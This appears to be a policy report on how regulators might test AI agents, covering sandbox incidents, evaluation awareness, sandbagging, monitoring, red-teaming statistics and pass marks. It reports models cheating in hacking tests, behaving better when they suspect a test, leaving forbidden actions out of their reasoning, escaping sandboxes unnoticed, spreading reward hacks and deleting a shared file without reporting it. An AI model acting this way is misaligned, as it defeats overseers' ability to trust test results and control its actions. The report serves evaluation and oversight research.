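Better design would have eased this dilemma in July. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and a local store of approved tools would probably have been enough. The dilemma is harder when the claim concerns real people or services, such as the hospital's suppliers. Before its supervised trial on one ward, the hospital could let the agent deal with two or three real suppliers under a low spending cap, with a pharmacist reading every message before it goes out. Each stage would add some realism and some risk, and the hospital would need evidence from one stage before starting the next.

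Closed test environments can also fail by accident. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the same outside partner had built all the evaluations. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

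In response to its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and redesigning its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In November the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. Together with the lessons that AISI drew, it suggests what a regulator could require before a risky test begins:

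- a written analysis of how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access
- no internet access unless the testers can justify it, and then only to the services the test needs
- passwords and access keys that expire quickly and that staff can revoke at once
- live monitoring that can block an action outside the test's scope
- an emergency shutdown that staff have tried out
- a check that the agent can complete the task by the intended route

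The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and the three attacks made despite an explicit ban show why. A regulator could also require that the shutdown not depend on software the agent can reach, and that the agent be unable to alter the logs. Singh and colleagues point out that corrupted evidence can make a system look safer than it is, even if nothing harmful leaves the sandbox. Testers should also limit what an agent can learn about them. In April, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

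Rules that apply only to deployment would not have covered the July incident, because it happened during a test by a government body. To cover such incidents, the requirements would have to bind assessors as well as developers. The EU AI Act distinguishes laboratory testing from real-world testing, and a laboratory test connected to the open internet doesn't fit neatly into either category.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, though it hopes that good practice will later inform formal standards. A regulator that already demands test results could go further without much new law by refusing results from an environment that lacked these controls. Small assessors might then struggle to pay for a secure test environment, and governments could let them use a shared one.

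## Can a system that recognises a test still be tested?

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after American regulators refused to certify its diesels for the following year.

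The laboratories that tested Volkswagen's diesel cars measured them accurately, but in a state that drivers never experienced. A test of an AI model can go wrong in the same way, although the comparison has limits. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect the test, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. But a model can learn to recognise tests as a by-product of training, and its developer may know no more about this than the regulator does. A few drives with the right equipment exposed the fraud because the cars polluted on every trip, but an agent might handle thousands of real tasks well and one very badly, so a few checks could miss the failure.

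### Noticing, adjusting and hiding

Evaluation awareness is a problem only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" to mean that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic asks for this in its guidelines for its Claude models, which may point out that they suspect a test but should act as if the consequences could be real. Assessors could trust the test results of a model that followed this rule perfectly, even if it recognised every test.

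A model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Sandbagging is a separate problem, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability so that testers underestimate it. An agent can also cheat by using a forbidden method to reach the right answer, which makes it look more capable than it is. The hospital's ordering agent would be cheating if it kept every simulated ward above its minimum stock by editing the stock records.

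### How often models notice

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

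OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document describing the model's tests, similarly reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement says the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

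How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how well it recognises tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. When the models could reason before acting, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17 per cent of cases, against 36 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers asked the two models to tell these tests from real work, Opus 4.5 did slightly better.

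### Does noticing a test improve behaviour?

A tester can tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports such an experiment using a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began by explaining that the task measured agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the previous version, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent.

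The comparison took a couple of days and used a single honeypot, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They fit peralice's other observations. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary coding task. It may have become better at spotting traps without becoming much more honest.

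The same doubt applies to Anthropic's own results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from the system card that Mythos 5.2, placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

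Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain most of the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent, and the sandbox figures alone are not enough to tell which. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over the same question in their analyses of July's cyber test, where newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

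Models also misbehave in exercises that look very much like tests. For a study published in July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, researchers gave five models hacking tasks in simulated networks. Each task asked the model to find a hidden string of characters within a stated scope and set of rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model then read the full record of each run and flagged any action that broke the rules or went out of scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

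| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise and probing the scoring software for answers. The real rates of cheating may be higher, because the monitoring model probably missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the differences in rates depend heavily on how each developer trains its models.

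The models broke the rules in roughly one run in ten, even though a hidden string and a list of rules are strong hints that a task is an exercise. Suspecting a test evidently does not always restrain a model. Whether it does may depend on what the model thinks the test is for, since a model that believes it is in a hacking contest has less reason to behave well than one that believes someone is checking its honesty.

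AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating the institute's published scores, and they believe no cheating has affected those scores. Checking takes time and cannot always make a result reliable. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks when it does not suspect a test, never misbehaves when it does, and suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs. The first two conditions are assumptions, and only the 96 per cent comes from AISI's work. Using that figure here also assumes that every passing thought about a test is a suspicion strong enough to change the model's behaviour.

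Under these assumptions, the model misbehaves only in the 4 per cent of test runs where it suspects nothing, and in one in twenty of those:

0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

The testers therefore observe a rate 25 times lower than the one they want to measure. If they carry out 122 runs, as many as AISI did in its July cyber test, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.998¹²², or about 78 per cent. If the model never suspected a test, the chance would be 0.95¹²², or about 0.2 per cent, so a clean result would be strong evidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 5 per cent of tasks. With a suspicious model, the testers should expect a clean result even if the rate is 5 per cent.

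The most pessimistic assumption is that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. In peralice's experiment, telling Fable 5.2 about the test cut its cheating to about a fifth. If suspicion has the same effect here, the model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the runs where it suspects a test, compared with 5 per cent of the others, and the observed rate is 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.05, or about 1.2 per cent.

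| Assumption about the model | Rate that testers observe | Chance that 122 runs are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| Never suspects a test | 5% | 0.2% |
| Suspects one in 96% of runs, and then misbehaves in 1% | 1.2% | 24% |
| Suspects one in 96% of runs, and then never misbehaves | 0.2% | 78% |

Discarding the runs in which the model suspects a test would leave only about 5 of the 122, which is too few to rely on. Even if the model misbehaved in 5 per cent of such runs, there would be a 77 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in any of the 5. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, the testers would need 59 runs in which the model suspects nothing, and getting those would take about 1,500 runs in total.

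How much this matters to the hospital depends on how often the model also suspects a test in real use. If it never does, the hospital should expect 50 bad orders in every thousand. If it wrongly suspects a test in half of its real tasks, and never misbehaves when it does, the hospital should expect 25. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of them, it will misbehave as rarely in real use as it did in the sandbox, so the test was accurate. A developer that publishes how often its model suspects a test during testing should therefore also publish how often it does so in real use.

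### Hidden ability

Sandbagging would undermine any rule that applies only to models with dangerous skills. A model that hid its skill at hacking, for instance, could escape the review set up by the executive order of June 2026.

There is little sign that models deliberately underperform on tests of their own accord. By the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Anthropic found no instances when it monitored the use of Mythos 5.1. Still, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

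These findings depend on the reliability of methods for detecting sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published a test of ten such methods, run as a game between two teams. One team trained several models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training a model on a single correct example of a task brought out the hidden ability, but it also raised the scores of some models that had not been underperforming. An assessor could use this method to find out what a model can do, but not to prove that it had been sandbagging. The method also requires permission to retrain the model, which few outside assessors have.

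A low score can also have an innocent cause. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when evaluators tested Anthropic's Fable 5, its safeguards sometimes blocked a question and passed it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so a careless evaluator could have graded the older model's work as Fable's.

### Tests that look like real work

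The obvious remedy is to remove the clues. Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the users and software that another model interacts with. By default, the simulating model tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses, so they copied the tools and working methods of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also collected tasks that AISI staff had given Claude Code and ran summaries of those tasks through the simulator.

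Models were shown one record of real work and one from the simulator and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance on these ordinary tasks, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. So testers could make a simulation realistic enough that the leading models of late 2025 could not reliably tell it from real work, at least for everyday coding.

The simulator was less convincing when the researchers gave the models an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Models still recognised these runs as tests because the task itself was suspicious, however lifelike its surroundings. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, since models probably rarely get such tasks in real life. They add that the test still represents real behaviour if a real task of the same kind would arouse the same suspicion. That is a fair reply, but it does not cover a model that waits until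 it is confident that nobody will catch it. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that they might have missed a model that waited in this way.

The hospital could replay real tasks too. It could give the ordering agent last winter's stock levels and unedited supplier messages, spelling mistakes included, and plant a few false recalls among them. The replay would become less realistic once the agent ordered something that the pharmacist had not, because the recorded replies would no longer fit and a simulator would have to invent new ones. Ordinary work also contains few temptations, so testers have to make up the most important situations. An agent that does an entirely new job has no past tasks to replay.

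### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also look inside the network for signs that a model is aware of being tested. For its system card on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applied interpretability tools to transcripts from an automated audit of the model. These tools translate patterns of activity in a model into something people can read. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant the model had internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. According to cheema, 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

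This method can reveal suspicions that a model never writes down. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In the 43 per cent, awareness might have stopped the model from doing something harmful, or merely made it more talkative.

A more informative experiment is to suppress the model's internal signs of awareness and run the test again. Anthropic tried this on Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that the model misbehaved more in some cases. However, the suppression can disturb more of the network than intended, so some of the extra misbehaviour might come from that damage. The method also requires access to the model's weights. Even with that access, Anthropic still warns in its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

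An assessor without access to the weights can repeat peralice's comparison by running the same tasks with and without a notice that they are a test. A regulator could require developers to report the difference, which would require little more than running the tests twice. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one is harder to interpret, because a model that already treats the tasks as a likely test without the notice would probably behave the same way with it.

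### Monitoring after release

After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the European Union began testing new types of car on the road as well as in the laboratory. The equivalent for an AI agent is to monitor it in real use. If the monitoring never stops, it matters less whether the agent knows about it, because there is no unmonitored period in which it could behave differently.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitors can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, but adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. One AI model often reviews another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this kind of review depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

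One of these properties is that a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave such content out in real use. The Decoder notes that in the July study of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent.

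Monitors that check what a model does but not what it writes can also fail. AISI used such a monitor when it told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

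This result is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1 per cent because the two tests measured different things. AISI measured whether the model could escape unnoticed when told to try, with its safeguards switched off, while Anthropic measured how often it went outside the sandbox while doing other work. A hospital needs AISI's number to help it judge how much damage a misbehaving agent could do before anyone noticed, and Anthropic's to help it judge how often to expect misbehaviour.

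AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan. But a monitor that only raises an alarm does not prevent irreversible actions. For those, the hospital still needs the payment system's own limits, which apply whether or not the agent suspects a test.

Monitors need testing too. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that evaluators embedded in a developer check specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of its agents and would detect an agent that had escaped the company's control. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The evaluators would also check whether the monitors can be trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own models, so a monitor may be as good at recognising a test as the agent it watches.

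## How much testing and red-teaming is enough?

Even if a system behaves in tests exactly as it does in real use, a regulator who requires tests has to say how many to run. Suppose the hospital's ordering agent fills 300 simulated orders without a mistake. If it made mistakes in 1 per cent of orders, the chance of getting 300 in a row right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

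For n clean runs, the highest failure rate p that the testers cannot rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when that limit is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the limit is about 1 per cent, or 10,000 failures a day for an agent that does a million tasks a day. The true number may be far lower. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean runs.

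A single mistake raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the agent would need about 470 runs to support the same claim. A developer might prefer to discard the batch and start again. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of runs will complete a batch of 300 without one about once in 20 tries, so a developer who kept trying would eventually get such a batch. A rule must therefore require developers to report every batch and decide in advance when to stop testing. That decision can be based on precision instead of a fixed number of runs. AISI publishes a tool that keeps testing where a result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough.

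The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent, which may not be true of agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent did so if the check had accepted the teammate's cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 per cent still cheated. If the hospital's 300 runs came from 30 teams of ten agents, and the agents in each team either all cheated or all behaved, the testers would have only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

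### Test miles for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this arithmetic to cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. The number of miles a driverless fleet must cover without a death to show that it is no worse is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving a mile without a death. When C is 95 per cent, n is 275 million miles, the same answer as dividing 3 by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

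That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes nobody dies. The table shows the miles needed for harder versions and for more common events, all at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet is no worse than human drivers, if it has no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
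| The fleet is 20 per cent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row shows that the hundred cars would need to drive for about 500 years for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement in the death rate.

Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level, the required test distance would fall from 275 million miles to about 64 million, so a rule that sets a failure rate must also set a confidence level to determine how much testing is needed. They conclude that developers cannot prove safety before release through test driving. They recommend other test methods, pilot schemes, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

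Safety engineers raised two objections on a mailing list. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that test cars must meet the same conditions as human drivers, and meet them as often. A million miles on a dry motorway would prove little about how safely a car drives in a city in the rain. A later post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Engineers take precautions when they build a driverless car, so the useful question is how much the test driving adds to the confidence they already had.

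Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a car causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it causes them at ten times the human rate. After 30 million miles without a death, the probability that the car is the dangerous kind falls from 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. But if the dangerous car is only twice as bad as a human driver, the same miles lower the probability only to about 6 per cent. It therefore takes more driving to rule out a slightly dangerous car than a very dangerous one. As the post acknowledges, strong claims remain hard to prove, and much depends on how well founded the engineers' initial confidence was.

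### What driverless fleets have shown since

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. Those figures imply about 3 such crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a gap far too large to be luck. For all crashes with injuries, the company reports 841 fewer (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*).

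The mileage is much less informative about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so the fleet has only now driven far enough for a record without deaths to be much evidence of safety. A single death would raise the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers the researchers choose. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles, matched them by vehicle type, road type and location, which partly answers Thomas's objection. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate would be only about 33 per cent lower than the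 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. The national rate is probably less fair because it includes quiet country roads, but a regulator would have to choose a benchmark before seeing the results.

Pooled figures can hide local problems. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Raw crash counts can also overstate the risk. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as analysts told Quartz (2026), so their record is weak evidence of how safely they would drive elsewhere.

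Waymo collected these miles after regulators allowed its cars onto the road without drivers. In the spring of 2026 it drove roughly 50 million miles, more than a test fleet of a hundred cars could cover in two years. A regulator who had demanded 275 million miles before approval would still not have them, and by Waymo's figures human drivers would have had 55 more serious crashes in the meantime. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence for approval in stages, provided the first stage is small enough that the public can bear the cars' mistakes.

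### Attackers do not choose at random

Random trials estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use. Attackers search for failures, and once they find one they can repeat it. If a particular false recall notice makes the hospital's agent buy from a stranger, a fraudster can send it to every hospital that uses the agent, even if real suppliers would send such a notice only once in a billion messages. The rule of three gives no upper limit on this risk, however many ordinary orders the agent completes.

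The longer testers search for failures, the more they are likely to find. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI models for prizes. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in November 2026 attackers broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3 per cent of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4 per cent. If attempts were independent, it would take about 1,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of breaking the most resistant model at least once, and about 25 for the least resistant. Skilled attackers may need fewer because they learn from their failures.

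Larger red-teaming efforts have broken every model they tested. Gray Swan (2025) reported that 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded in a contest held with AISI in the spring of 2025. In a contest reported in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 models, and Gray Swan found that every model failed at least once. A requirement that no attack succeed would therefore be easy to meet in a small exercise but impossible in a large one.

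The choice of testers matters as much as the hours they spend. In one tally from Gray Swan's contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and found 157,308 successful attacks, but only 1,179 of the entrants, or 26 per cent, found any. A regulator who had picked five entrants at random would have had a 22 per cent chance of choosing five who found nothing. Many entrants presumably gave up early, and professionals should do better, but a small team's failure to find successful attacks may still reflect the team's limits more than the model's security.

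Effort also matters when the attacker is an AI model. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so a test with a lower limit would have underestimated what the model could do.

### What a red-team rule must specify

A law that merely requires "red-teaming" leaves nearly all of this to the developer. Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed early exercises and found that they differed widely in purpose, in what they tested and in what they reported. They warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". For the hospital's agent, a more useful rule might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

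| The rule fixes | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Skill | Testers who have broken similar agents, and a pharmacist who knows what a real recall looks like |
| Effort | At least 1,000 attempts and 200 hours for each harm |
| Access | The agent's instructions and tools, with its safeguards on and then off |
| Tools | Current attack software, including AI models that write and refine attacks |
| Harms | A wrong drug, a payment to a stranger, a leaked patient record |
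| Findings | A full list for the assessor, a deadline for repairs, and a second round of attacks |

Testing with the safeguards off shows what the agent could do, and testing with them on shows how hard they are to get around.

Red-teaming tools need regular updating. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. A red-teaming exercise run a month earlier would have missed this technique, however skilled the team.

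Developers can also fix a flaw too narrowly. If the hospital's red team reports one false recall form, the developer might train the agent to reject only that form, leaving it vulnerable to one with different wording. The second round should therefore use new attacks. Gray Swan similarly keeps the questions in its standard tests private, because a model trained on them may pass without being any safer. An assessor could likewise receive every detail of the findings while the public sees only their number and seriousness.

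### Where to put the pass mark

One of Gray Swan's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one case, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

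OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A pass mark of 10 per cent would admit Astra, Neon, Fable and Opus, one of 5 per cent would exclude Neon, and one of 1 per cent would admit only Astra. Nothing in these scores justifies choosing one pass mark over another. A regulator could choose a level that the best models already meet, but it might still be too lax for a model used in a hospital and needlessly strict for one used to write a newsletter.

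It makes more sense to base the amount of testing on how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the hospital places 73,000 orders a year and will accept one serious mistake. If the payment system and the pharmacist stop 99 of every 100 wrong orders, the agent can make 100 mistakes a year, a rate of about 0.14 per cent. By the rule of three, about 2,200 test runs without a mistake would support the claim that the agent stays within that rate. Without the other safeguards, the hospital would need about 219,000. Adding a safeguard is often less expensive than running enough tests to show that the agent doesn't need one.

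An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 0.8 per cent. If that scenario involved deleting other people's files, a company with shared storage should avoid the model despite its low average. A pass mark therefore needs to limit the cheating rate in each serious scenario as well as the average.

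A low score can also be due to chance. If testers ran each of 25 scenarios five times, a score of 0.8 per cent would mean one cheat in 125 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 3.8 per cent. A regulator who wanted 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent would therefore have to reject the model or ask for more runs. Gray Swan's variants add runs, but repeating a familiar scenario reveals little about how a model would behave in an unfamiliar one.

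The score also depends on how reliably testers detect cheating. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on people or AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. If they miss half the cases, a score of 0.8 per cent means a real rate of 1.6 per cent. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, although an agent may also find loopholes that nobody planted.

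In tests for dangerous abilities, one success can be enough to show that a model has the ability. OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for hacking in words instead of percentages. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Early tests of Astra left OpenAI unable to rule this out, so the company stepped up its testing of safeguards. Under such a standard, uncertainty counts against the developer, but people can still disagree about what "many" means.

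### Tests that models outgrow

A pass mark is useful only while the test can separate strong models from weak ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 and solved an industrial control network that no model had beaten.

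AISI had already warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show which models were best. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

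AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use either model to break into a well-guarded company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it beats this network at least 78 per cent of the time, but not to tell how much harder a network it could beat. AISI can still compare the two Astra models by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

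A test with several difficulty levels stays useful for longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges in the company's FrontierCyber test and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 17 per cent, respectively. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, so the test can still measure improvement in the next model.

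In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months, and later models improved faster than the February rate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at the February rate, the length would double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy and grow about fourteenfold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect.

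A statute that named a particular test could be out of date before it came into force. Legislators could instead require a test with at least one level that no current model passes, and state what happens when a model passes every level. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the developer of a model that passes every level can no longer make the simplest safety case, which is that the model is unable to do the harm. In 2024, AISI published a template for making that case about hacking. The developer of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra must argue instead that its safeguards will hold and that only trusted people can use a version without them. Much of the evidence for that argument has to come from red-teaming, so the red-teamers' skill, time and access matter more as models improve.

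## Which systems need a certificate, and when does it lapse?

Once a regulator has chosen its tests, it has to decide which systems must take them and how long a pass stays valid. A law can select systems by the computing used to train the underlying model, the model's measured abilities, the system's purpose, or the system's permissions. The table applies a simple version of each rule to four imaginary systems.

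| System | Training above 10^26 operations | Strong at hacking | Purpose on the EU's high-risk list | Can spend money without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's ordering agent, on a mid-sized model | No | No | No | Yes |
| The hospital's recruitment agent, on the same model | No | No | Yes | No |
| A small model with no tools, retrained for hacking | No | Yes | No | No |
| A very large chatbot that knows a lot about pathogens but is poor at hacking | Yes | No | No | No |

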